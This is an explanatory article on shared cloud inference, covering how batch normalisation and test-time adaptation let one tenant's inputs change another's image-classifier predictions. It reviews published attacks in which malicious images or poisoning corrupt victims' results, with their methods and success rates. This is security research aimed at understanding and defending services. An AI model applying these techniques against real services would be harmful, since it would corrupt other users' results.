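# Shared cloud inference on mixed batches: how one customer's inputs can affect another's results

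## How a shared, self-updating model mixes its users' inputs

Shared cloud inference uses one copy of a machine-learning model to answer many customers' requests. A customer, or *tenant* in cloud computing, sends an input such as a photograph, and the service returns a prediction such as a class label. To use its hardware efficiently, the service usually groups requests that arrive close together into a *batch* and runs the model on all of them in one pass. For an ordinary model with fixed weights, batching should not affect anyone's result. But in some models the calculation for one input uses values from the rest of the batch, and some services also update the model on the batch itself. One tenant's input can then change another tenant's prediction, even though neither sees the other's data.

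Most of the published research on this problem concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and in particular classifiers that go on adapting after deployment. (How far commercial services adapt on mixed traffic in this way is a separate question. The attack papers mostly posit a service that does.)

### Batching and batch normalisation

Services process inputs in batches because it is efficient. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, point out that computing over a batch can be much more efficient than running the same number of separate computations, because modern hardware works in parallel. They were discussing training, but the argument also applies to serving. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, describe streams of many thousands of examples per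 second, and specialised chips whose cost is spread well over batches of hundreds or thousands. Each batch exists for only milliseconds before the predictions must be returned.

Whether the inputs in a batch affect each other depends on what the model does with them, and for many image classifiers the answer lies in one kind of layer. A neural network turns a picture into numbers in stages, and at each stage it has a set of *channels*, each of which responds to some feature of the picture. The number a channel produces for a given input is its activation. Batch normalisation rescales the activations in each channel so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. For a batch of $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in one channel:

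$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\hat{x}_i+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the *batch statistics*, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. (In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a channel has one activation per position in the picture, and the averages run over positions as well as inputs.)

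Suppose a batch holds four images, each from a different tenant, with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 2 in one channel. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The 3 belongs to the victim and one of the 2s belongs to an attacker, who replaces their image with one that produces a 10. The mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to 3.54.

| Input | Activation | Normalised | Activation under attack | Normalised under attack |
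|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 | −1.41 | 1 | −0.85 |
| Bystander | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.57 |
| Victim | 3 | +1.41 | 3 | −0.28 |
| Attacker | 2 | 0 | 10 | +1.70 |

The victim sent the same picture both times, but its activation is now slightly below the batch average instead of well above it. Networks commonly follow this step with a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the network would therefore go from strongly detecting this channel's feature in the victim's picture to not detecting it at all.

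Using only four inputs exaggerates the effect. Take 200 inputs with the same mix of values and again turn a single 2 into a 10. The mean rises only to 2.04, but the deviation rises to 0.90, and the victim's normalised value drops from 1.41 to 1.06. An outlier acts mostly through the variance, because the variance uses its squared distance from the mean. A real attacker also cannot set activations directly and has to search for pixels that produce them. On the other hand, a real network has many such layers. Wu, Jia and colleagues note in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) that a perturbation to some inputs affects the statistics layer by layer, so a small early shift feeds into the next layer's calculation.

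Ioffe and Szegedy knew about this dependence and removed it for deployment. After training, their network normalises with a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data. They wrote that "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". With the mean fixed at 2 and the standard deviation at 0.71, the victim's 3 stays at +1.41 whatever the attacker sends. The attacker's 10 becomes 11.3, which affects only the attacker's own result.

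### Why anyone would give this up

Fixed statistics work badly when the inputs stop resembling the training data. The standard test is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for two collections of small images, with 10 and 100 classes respectively and 10,000 test images each. The corruptions represent bad weather and bad cameras. The paper distinguishes this average-case test from the worst case, in which someone tailors a perturbation to the classifier. Attack studies use the corrupted images to represent a service's ordinary traffic and then add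 an adversary.

*Test-time adaptation* (TTA) is the practice of updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. In its simplest form, the service recomputes the batch statistics on every incoming batch, which Nado and colleagues call prediction-time batch normalisation and describe as a one-line code change. The intuition is that fog pushes the activations of all the foggy pictures in roughly the same direction, so subtracting the batch's own mean removes much of the fog's effect. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that, at the highest corruption severity, recomputing the statistics cut a network's error from 40.8% to 17.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 67.2% to 42.6% on CIFAR-100-C. However, Nado and colleagues report that the method gives mixed results on pre-trained models and seems to do less well under more natural kinds of shift.

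Wang and colleagues' own method, TENT, goes further and changes weights as well. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c),$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is a measure of indecision: with two classes, a 50/50 prediction has entropy 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33. Computing it takes no labels, and Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy tend to be right more often, so pushing entropy down can serve as a crude substitute for supervision. On each batch, TENT recomputes the statistics and then takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts,

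$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta},$$

with $\eta$ the step size. These parameters make up less than 1% of the model, and everything else stays fixed. On ImageNet-C this brought the error to 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone.

For a single input, entropy minimisation has a useless solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Wang and colleagues avoid this in TENT by optimising parameters that all the inputs share over the whole batch. The coupling between inputs is therefore part of how the objective works, so an engineer can't simply remove it.

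Four other methods recur in the attack literature:

- RPL (robust pseudo-labelling), which Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) proposed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, treats the model's top guess as the true label and trains on it with a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels.
- EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), skips inputs with uncertain predictions and inputs that resemble what it has already used, and penalises changes to weights that matter for the original data.
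- SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), also skips uncertain inputs, steers the weights towards regions where a noisy update does little harm, and resets the model if its predictions collapse.
- CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* by Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), takes its training labels from a slow-moving average of the model (the "teacher") and at every step restores a few randomly chosen weights to their original values.

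Later work mostly keeps these mechanisms and adds safeguards. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a constraint on the model's internal features. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes a successor to CoTTA that filters out unreliable inputs before they influence the teacher.

The safeguards address failures that happen without an attack, and a shared service makes those failures more likely. In the SAR paper, Niu and colleagues identify three conditions under which adaptation may fail to help or even do harm: batches that mix several kinds of shift, very small batches, and batches in which some classes are heavily over-represented. Traffic from unrelated tenants could easily create the first condition, for example by mixing one tenant's foggy street scenes with another's blurred product photographs. At worst, the model collapses and assigns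 every input to the same class. Accuracy can also decline more slowly. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment that ran CoTTA through the same CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, and with one setting of the teacher, its accuracy eventually fell below that of a competing technique.

### Three routes between tenants

Wu and colleagues attribute the dependence between inputs to two sources, the recomputed batch statistics and the update to the weights. Splitting the weight update by timing gives three routes, which helps show who can affect whom.

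In the worked example, the attacker's input affects the victim's result through *batch statistics*. The two inputs must be in the same batch. The model learns nothing from them, and the effect ends with that batch.

In a *same-batch update*, the service updates the weights on a batch and then classifies that batch with the updated weights. The attacker again has to share the victim's batch, but now its input also contributes to the gradient that changes the model for everyone in the batch. Wu and colleagues describe test-time adaptation this way, as do Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, where the service computes new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ from the old parameters $\theta_t$ and the batch $X^{(t)}$, and returns $f_{\theta_{t+1}}(X^{(t)})$.

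*Carried-over state is* anything that one batch changes and later batches use. It is usually the model's weights, but if a service keeps a running average of its normalisation statistics, that carries over too. An attacker can therefore affect a victim's results without sharing a batch with them, even if the victim's request arrives after the attacker has left.

How one user's inputs can affect another's results depends on fairly small implementation choices, such as whether the service predicts before or after it updates the model. By default, TENT classifies a batch before updating, to save computation, so an update affects only later batches unless the service runs the model on the same batch again. EATA, as published, also predicts before it updates. A result for a service that updates first may therefore not hold for one that predicts first, even if both use TENT.

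| Arrangement | Batch statistics | Same-batch update | Carried-over state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statistics and fixed weights | closed | closed | closed |
| Prediction-time batch normalisation | open | closed | closed |
| TENT, predicting before the update | open | closed | open |
| TENT, predicting after the update | open | open | open |
| The same, with weights restored after each batch | open | open | closed |
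| TENT with group or layer normalisation, predicting before the update | closed | closed | open |
| One input at a time, with weights restored after each | closed | closed | closed |

Group and layer normalisation, in the second-last row, are alternatives to batch normalisation that compute their statistics within a single input, so the way the service groups its requests doesn't affect them. The SAR paper found that adaptation is more stable with them, although entropy minimisation on such models can still collapse. Wu and colleagues left single-input methods, in the last row, out of their study on the grounds that they avoid the risk by making independent predictions and usually perform worse than batched methods. Restoring the weights after every batch also has a drawback, because the model cannot build on earlier inputs. Niu and colleagues argue that this limits the gains when there are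 many inputs.

### Isolation

The property that a tenant would want from such a service is *isolation*, in the sense that computer security calls noninterference: a tenant's output stays the same whatever the other tenants submit. Write $x$ for everything one tenant sends, $z$ and $z'$ for any two things that everyone else might send, before or alongside it, and $y(x, z)$ for the answers the tenant gets back. Isolation holds if

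$$y(x, z) = y(x, z') \quad \text{for all } x, z, z'.$$

Without the words "before or alongside", a service could meet the definition of isolation even if earlier users' inputs affected later results through carried-over state. Isolation also differs from confidentiality. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) observes that a standard cloud service generally stops users from seeing each other's queries. A service can do this perfectly and still let one user's inputs affect another's results.

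A single counterexample disproves isolation. In the worked example, the choice between sending a 2 and sending a 10 is a counterexample if the resulting shift from +1.41 to −0.28 carries through to the victim's output. Proving isolation is harder because testing can't cover every possible $z$. It requires an argument about how the model computes its outputs.

Much ordinary serving also fails to meet the definition if it is applied down to the last digit. Willison (2025), on his blog, quotes work from Thinking Machines Lab on why language-model services return different outputs for the same prompt. The main reason it gives is that server load varies, which changes the batch size and, in turn, slightly changes the numerical results. This can happen even when the model's weights are fixed. Other people's traffic can therefore affect a tenant's output, but an attacker needs to be able to steer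 that effect towards a particular error, or at least towards more errors.

### Comparing attacks

Papers on this subject assume such different attackers that their headline numbers are hard to compare without knowing what each attacker controls, what it can observe, and which route it uses.

Nguyen and Nguyen divide each batch into attacker inputs, which the adversary submits; victim inputs, which the adversary wants to affect; and benign inputs, which are the rest. These are roles, and inputs with different roles need not come from different users or devices. In some attacks, the adversary has no particular victim and tries to raise the error on all benign inputs.

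Control covers how many inputs the attacker can place in a batch, when it can submit them, and how far it may alter them. Many papers set a *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any pixel. A budget of 16/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 16, which keeps the picture recognisable. Wu and colleagues set no budget in their main experiments and require only that each malicious input be a valid image. They reason that the targeted picture stays untouched, but they also test restricted versions in case someone inspects the uploads. Su and colleagues object to attacks that inject all their poisoned inputs before adaptation begins, since in practice an attacker would have to work while other people are using the service.

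Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the live model, including all the updates so far. In a *grey-box* attack, they know only the initial model, for instance because the operator started from a public checkpoint. In a *black-box* attack, they see only the outputs to their own queries. Su and colleagues consider white-box access overly optimistic for an adapting service, because the weights keep changing on a machine the attacker can't reach. Black-box attacks are also difficult, because standard methods query a static model many times, and here every query may change the model. Attackers usually get around this with a *surrogate model*, a local stand-in on which they prepare inputs that they hope will work on the real one.

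The papers disagree most sharply about whether the attacker can see the other part, the rest of the batch. Wu and colleagues let the attacker read the benign inputs, as a malicious insider might. Su and colleagues, and later Nguyen and Nguyen, rule this out. Reading the batch lets an attacker tailor its inputs to the exact pictures they will share batch statistics with. Without that access, the attacker has to craft inputs that work against pictures it has never seen.

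Papers use *attack success rate* (ASR) for two different measurements. It most naturally means the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. In Wu and colleagues' targeted attack, the goal is to make the model give one chosen picture one chosen wrong label. In Nguyen and Nguyen's, it is to make the model give such a label to inputs carrying a particular visual trigger. Su and colleagues instead use the term for the classification error on benign inputs, which can be high without any attack. TENT misclassifies 44.0% of ImageNet-C with no adversary present, so an ASR of 44% by this definition would mean the attack had no effect, while forcing one chosen label out of 1,000 in 44% of attempts would be a serious result. When ASR means the error rate, the informative number is the increase over the error without an attack.

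## The 2023 attack in which the adversary could read the whole batch

In 2023 Wu and colleagues introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, in which a few malicious images in a batch could make a classifier that adapts to each batch mislabel someone else's unaltered image. They knew of no earlier work on the security of test-time adaptation, so they defined their own threat model, with a strong attacker. The attacker knows the model's weights just before it adapts to the batch, including any changes from earlier batches. The attacker can read every benign input in the batch but can't alter any of them, and can add a limited number of images. The attacker has no access to the training data and, in most of the experiments, doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service runs.

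Later work by Su and colleagues and by Nguyen and Nguyen dropped the assumption that the attacker has access to benign inputs. The 2023 attack also assumes, less obviously, that the attacker can place a chosen number of images in the victim's batch, which could be very hard to do on a busy service.

### Three goals

Here $M$ denotes the attacker's images, $B$ the other inputs in the batch, and $\theta^*$ the model after it has adapted to the whole batch. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives a high probability to the stated label.

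In the *targeted* attack, the attacker wants the model to give one particular picture $x_v$ one particular wrong label $y'$:

$$\min_M \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_v),\, y'\big)$$

In the *indiscriminate* attack, they want as many errors as possible on the benign inputs, whose correct labels are $y_B$, so they maximise the loss:

$$\min_M \; -\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(B),\, y_B\big)$$

The *stealthy targeted* attack addresses a side effect of the targeted one. Enough malicious images to change the victim's label may also spoil other predictions in the batch, and someone might notice. The attacker therefore adds a second term for the remaining benign inputs $R$, with a weight $\omega$ that sets how much they care about stealth:

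$$\min_M \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_v),\, y'\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(R),\, y_R\big)$$

The last two objectives use the correct labels of other people's pictures, which an attacker can't learn just by reading the batch. The attacker could probably use the model's predictions from before the attack instead. These might even work better for the stealthy version, because it aims to leave everyone else's results unchanged.

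### Searching for the images

The optimisation has two levels because the attacker's choice of images changes the model that will classify them. The attacker searches for effective images in the outer problem. The inner problem is the service's adaptation of its model to the batch, which the attacker must simulate again for every candidate set.

Wu and colleagues solve the outer problem by projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial images. At each step, the attacker:

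- combines the current malicious images with the benign ones and recomputes the batch statistics, layer by layer;
- optionally simulates the service's update to the weights;
- computes the loss for the chosen goal, and its gradient with respect to every pixel of the malicious images;
- moves each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to a valid image.

They run this for 500 steps. The gradient passes from the victim's prediction back through the batch statistics to the attacker's pixels. For a single normalised channel with weight $w$, differentiating the output for the victim with respect to one malicious activation $x_i$ gives

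$$\frac{\partial f(x_v)}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{w}{n\sigma}\left(1 + \hat{x}_v\,\hat{x}_i\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_v$ and $\hat{x}_i$ are the normalised activations of the victim and the attacker. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has a minus sign before the product, but carrying out the differentiation gives a plus.) The 1 in the brackets comes from the mean and the product from the variance. If the attacker's activation is average for the channel, only the effect on the mean remains. If both activations are two standard deviations above the mean, the effect is five times as large. The factor $1/n$ means that one input has less influence in a bigger batch.

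In most experiments, the attacker skips the optional step of simulating the weight update and treats the weights as fixed. Across the methods and datasets, simulating the update mostly changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, and it made the search take about ten times as long. With five malicious images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, for example, the targeted attack on TENT succeeded in 75.73% of trials without the simulated update and 74.93% with it. An attacker who skips the step also doesn't need to know which method the service uses.

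The shortcut works because most of the effect on the current batch comes through changes in the batch statistics. The services in these experiments take one step per batch using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, which typically changes each scale and shift by no more than about 0.001. Batch statistics can change far more. In the earlier example with 200 inputs, one outlier raised a channel's standard deviation by more than a quarter.

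The attack was usually most successful against services that only recompute the statistics. Wu and colleagues say this is because the attack exploits only that recomputation, but this can't be the full explanation, because simulating the weight update didn't restore the success rate. With 20 malicious images on CIFAR-100-C, the success rate was 93.73% against recomputed statistics alone and 72.80% against TENT. When the attacker accounted for TENT's update, it was still only 72.27%. One possible reason is that the weights carried over from trial to trial. By the later trials, TENT had adapted to many batches and may have been making more confident predictions, which are harder to change.

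A bigger weight update weakened the attack. Raising the learning rate to 0.005 cut the success rate against TENT with five images from 75.73% to 52.00%, and taking five steps per batch instead of one cut it to 58.13%. With 20 images, the success rate stayed at 98% or higher for every method with either change.

An attack can also work through the update alone, without batch statistics. The paper tests this on *test-time training*, which adapts a model by training it to predict how each image is rotated. The model used group normalisation, so the inputs shared no statistics. The attacker submitted upside-down images, and 40 of them in a batch of 200 raised the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images from 14.50% to 25.39%.

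### Results

The main evaluation used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at the middle of the five corruption severities, in batches of 200. Each batch was one trial, with a victim picture and a wrong label chosen at random. There were 750 trials for each CIFAR set and 375 for ImageNet-C. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the victim's picture received exactly the chosen label.

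Of the six adaptation methods, one only recomputes the batch statistics and another is TENT. The other four update the weights using the model's own predictions as labels. Hard PL trains on the top prediction and Soft PL on the full set of probabilities. Robust PL is the RPL method of Rusak and colleagues, and Conjugate PL derives its labels from the loss function used in the original training.

| Test set | Malicious images in 200 | ASR, recomputed statistics only | ASR, TENT | ASR, lowest of the six methods |
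|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.87% | 23.20% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.47% | 45.73% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.80% | 83.87% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.80% | 26.40% | 26.13% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.73% | 72.80% | 71.60% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 100% | 99.87% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.80% | 75.73% | 57.87% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.47% | 98.67% | 92.80% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

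In the paper's headline result, an attacker with ten malicious images, 5% of the batch, succeeded in over 92% of trials on ImageNet-C against every method. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of malicious images from 1 to 128, doubling it each time. Against recomputed statistics, the success rate came close to 100% at 64 images for CIFAR-10-C, 32 for CIFAR-100-C and 16 for ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-C may be the easiest of the three to attack because the model already makes many errors on it. Its error rate without an attack was about 48%, against 11% on CIFAR-10-C, so many of the randomly chosen victims would have received a wrong label anyway, though rarely the one the attacker wanted. The variation within ImageNet-C fits this explanation. Five malicious images succeeded in every trial on pictures with defocus blur but in only 48% of trials on pictures with altered brightness, which the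 model classifies more accurately. Success also rose with the severity of the corruption, which is a problem for the operator because badly corrupted inputs are the main reason to adapt the model.

The indiscriminate attack is measured by the error rate on benign inputs. When the model used recomputed statistics, 40 malicious images raised that rate from 10.73% to 28.02% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.52% to 58.41% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 images raised it from 47.79% to 79.03%, and five raised it by about nine percentage points.

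The paper tested the stealthy version on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images. With $\omega = 0.1$, accuracy on the other benign inputs fell by about two points, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. Monitoring overall accuracy would therefore be a poor way to detect the attack, especially as an operator normally has no labels for live traffic.

The attack also worked on other networks, though success rates varied. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the success rate against recomputed statistics was 79.07% on VGG-19, which has 16 batch-normalisation layers, and above 92% on two networks with 25 and 28 such layers. Wu and colleagues first suggested that networks with more of these layers are more vulnerable, but with only ten malicious images VGG-19 was the most vulnerable of the three. They then limited the claim to attacks with enough malicious images. A comparison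 of three networks that differ in many other ways can't really settle whether more layers increase vulnerability.

### Making the images look ordinary

An unconstrained malicious image can look like coloured noise, so the paper also tests images with a perturbation budget. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, a budget of 32/255 gave about the same success rate as no budget. At 8/255, where the changes are almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 images for a success rate near 100%, about twice as many as without a budget.

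The attacker can also disguise the malicious images by imitating the corruption that the service is already adapting to. The attacker adds artificial snow or fog to a clean photograph and optimises the flakes or haze for the attack. With 20 such images in a batch, the targeted attack succeeded in 60% to 68% of trials for snow and 72% to 84% for fog, depending on the adaptation method. These figures are rough because, by the paper's trial counts, each rests on only 25 batches, so a single batch changes the result by four percentage points.

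### How much of the batch the attacker needs

A 5% share of the batch would give the attacker little influence if they could affect only the mean. A channel's mean moves by the attacker's share multiplied by the distance between their average activation and everyone else's. To move the mean by one unit, ten inputs in a batch of 200 must therefore have activations that average 20 units away from the rest.

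The variance is easier to move. Suppose the attacker has a share $p$ of the batch, and all their inputs produce the same activation, at a distance $D$ from the mean of the others. If the others have variance $s^2$, then

$$\Delta\mu = pD, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-p)\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,D^2.$$

Suppose $p = 0.05$, $s = 1$ and the victim's activation is two standard deviations above the others' mean. With $D = 5$, the mean moves by only 0.25, but the standard deviation rises to 1.46, and the victim's normalised activation drops from 2 to 1.20. With $D = 20$, it drops to 0.22. The attacker can repeat this in every channel and every normalisation layer, so a 5% share can be enough even if no single activation is very extreme. The formula also suggests why the attacker needs more images when the perturbation budget is tight, since each image can then move the activations less.

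The result depends on the attacker's share of the victim's batch, which isn't the same as the attacker's share of the service's traffic. The main experiments assume the attacker's images are already in the batch. On a service that mixes its traffic at random, the number that land in a given batch depends on chance. For batches of 200, the probabilities are as follows.

| Attacker's share of traffic | At least 1 in the batch | At least 5 | At least 10 |
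|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 97% | 55% |

An attacker with 1% of the traffic will share most batches with other customers, but will have ten or more inputs in only about one batch in 25,000. That is too rare for a targeted attack on a picture that the victim sends only once. The attacker will have five or more inputs in about one batch in 19, and five were often enough on ImageNet-C. An indiscriminate attacker has an easier task because they can use any batch, and a small increase in errors across all batches may be worth having.

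Smaller batches help a low-volume attacker. Wu and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with batches of 10 to 200 inputs, keeping the malicious share at 10%. On ImageNet-C, the success rate stayed at 99% or higher. On CIFAR-10-C it varied little, and on CIFAR-100-C it fell in the smallest batches but remained above 60%. In a batch of ten, a 10% share is a single image. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic has at least one image in just under 10% of such batches, but has practically no chance of getting 20 images into a batch of 200. Large batches may therefore protect users more by making it unlikely that a small attacker fills enough of the batch than by reducing each input's influence.

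The published paper does test random batching, together with an attacker who can't read the benign inputs. (Wu and colleagues had left the second question to future work in an earlier preprint.) The attacker replaces the unseen inputs with training images that carry similar noise. They also make all their malicious images identical, so that it doesn't matter which ones reach the victim's batch. On ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise, the results were:

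| Malicious images per batch of 200 | Attacker's position | ASR, recomputed statistics only | ASR, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reads the batch | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | Cannot read it | 64% | 52% |
| 5 on average | Cannot read it, random batches | 60% | 44% |
| 10 | Reads the batch | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | Cannot read it | 100% | 92% |
| 10 on average | Cannot read it, random batches | 100% | 92% |

These figures also come from only 25 batches each, but the pattern is fairly clear. A small attack is less effective when the attacker can't see the benign inputs, while a larger one is affected much less. Random batching then makes little further difference. However, to average ten malicious images per batch, the attacker has to supply 5% of all the images the service processes. On a service handling 10,000 images a second, that means sending 500 a second while waiting for the victim. The attacker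 in this test also still knows the model's weights and has the victim's picture.

Good timing could reduce the number of requests the attacker needs. Services batch requests that arrive close together, so an attacker who knows when the victim will send a picture can submit a short burst around that moment and fill a large share of one batch with a tiny share of the day's traffic. This is hard to do with the version of the attack that reads the batch, because the attacker would have to see the benign inputs, run 500 forward and backward passes over the whole batch, and submit the resulting images before the batch closes, on a service that may have to answer within milliseconds. The attacker could instead prepare the images in advance using substitute pictures, but if the service updates its weights, the model may have changed by the time the burst arrives.

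## Attacks that change the model before the victim's request arrives

In Wu and colleagues' attack, the malicious images had to be in the same batch as the victim's picture. The two attacks below instead change state that the model carries over between batches, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a particular victim will send a request. But unlike Wu and colleagues' attack, neither can make the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen picture.

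### Preparing poison on a surrogate model

Cong, He and colleagues introduced what they believed was the first attack of this kind, the test-time poisoning attack (TePA), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The attacker is one of several users of the model and wants to lower its accuracy for everyone.

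This attacker knows much less than Wu and colleagues' attacker did. They never see the model's weights, its architecture or other people's inputs, and they don't use the predictions the service returns to them. But they know which adaptation method the service runs, and they have pictures that resemble its training data. Cong and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the method by comparing adaptation methods to ciphers, which experts can vet only if they are public.

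The attacker trains a surrogate model on their own pictures and uses it to prepare the poison before contacting the service. In the experiments, the services ran ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The main surrogate dataset was 70,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size. Against TENT and RPL, the surrogate was VGG-11, an older and quite different network. The attack therefore relies on *transfer*, the tendency of an image that misleads one network to mislead others too. To improve transfer, the attacker randomly resizes the image during the search, so that the result depends less on the surrogate's quirks.

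The poison depends on how the service adapts:

- **TTT** is test-time training, the rotation-prediction method that Wu and colleagues also attacked. The attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the predicted rotation as wrong as possible at all four angles.
- **DUA** (dynamic unsupervised adaptation) keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics and changes nothing else. The attacker only adds Gaussian noise to a picture, which doesn't require a surrogate.
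- **TENT and RPL** train on the model's own predictions. The attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the surrogate as undecided as possible, and uses the same images against both methods.

Poisoned images harm TENT only if they transfer imperfectly, leaving the live model unsure but still leaning towards some class. The gradient of the entropy is zero when a prediction is completely undecided, so an image that left the live model exactly balanced between all the classes would not change it. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score is largest when the prediction is about 82/18.

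In TePA, poison transfers between TENT and RPL, but TTT and DUA each need their own kind. The attacker therefore needs to know which adaptation method the service uses, even though a later paper, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), credits TePA with showing that poison transfers between methods.

### What the poison did

Cong and colleagues measured the damage by feeding poisoned images to a freshly deployed model and then testing it on 1,000 separate, unpoisoned images. With TTT and DUA, the service processes one image at a time, so no customers share a batch. With TENT and RPL, it processes batches of 200 and recomputes the batch statistics for each, so only the changed scales and shifts can carry the damage to the test images. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of state carried over from earlier inputs.

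The table gives accuracies from the conference version of the paper by Cong and colleagues for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images with severe glass blur. The last two columns show the accuracy when unpoisoned images with the same blur followed the poisoned ones, and the accuracy with the same unpoisoned images for a model that had received no poison.

| Method | Poison | Fresh model | After the poison | After benign images follow | Benign images only |
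|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 100 images | 62.9% | 26.0% | 57.4% (500 images) | 66.1% |
| DUA | 100 images | 58.1% | 46.3% | 66.7% (500 images) | 67.0% |
| TENT | 8,000 images | 63.9% | 57.4% | 60.9% (8,000 images) | 68.9% |
| RPL | 8,000 images | 63.9% | 59.6% | 62.7% (8,000 images) | 65.6% |

TTT was by far the easiest to damage. Cong and colleagues attribute this to TTT changing the whole feature extractor, while the other methods change only the normalisation layers. TENT and RPL suffered much less damage, even though the attacker sent them 80 times as many images. RPL was more robust than TENT but also gained less from benign traffic, because its loss function limits how strongly any one batch, helpful or harmful, can affect the model.

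The paper's best-known result is a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after only ten poisoned inputs. The introduction attributes this 34-percentage-point drop to TTT, but it comes from DUA, and none of the paper's TTT models starts at 76.20%. The model was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images. The attack on DUA used the simplest poison in the paper, pictures with random noise added. Without adaptation, the model's accuracy would have stayed at 76.20%.

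DUA's update rule helps explain why ten images were enough. After each input, the service mixes the statistics of the new picture, $\mu_t$, into its running average $\hat\mu$:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = (1-m_t)\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t, \qquad m_t = 0.1 \times 0.94^{\,t} + 0.005$$

It updates the variance in the same way. The weight $m_t$ given to a new picture starts at about 10% and decays to 0.5%, so early inputs count far more than late ones. Multiplying out the formula shows that ten poisoned inputs supply about 55% of the running average on a fresh model, but only about 5% if 500 benign inputs have arrived first. On the fresh model, everyone's pictures are then normalised largely as if they were noisy.

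### The head start

This dependence on timing is a weakness if an attacker rarely has a service to themselves, as Su and colleagues object. They count TePA among the attacks that need this head start. Cong and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't control when their inputs reach the model, and they did test some other orders of arrival on the same glass-blurred pictures.

Processing benign images first protected DUA from most of the effect of a small attack. Twenty poisoned images cut the accuracy of a fresh model from 58.1% to 52.7%, but after 500 benign images they cut it only from 67.0% to 66.3%. A larger attack of 500 poisoned images after 500 benign ones still lowered accuracy to 44.4%. TTT remained vulnerable to a small attack even after 5,000 benign images had raised its accuracy to 71.4%. One hundred poisoned images then lowered it to 48.8%.

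In these tests, though, the attacker still sends all the poison in one uninterrupted run. On a busy service, other customers' requests would break up that run, and the attack is weaker when the poison is mixed with live traffic. The attacker might get an uninterrupted run at a quiet hour or just after the operator restarts the service. A restart would especially help an attack on DUA if it also returned $m_t$ to its initial value. An operator who often resets the model to limit the damage could therefore give the attacker a fresh model each time.

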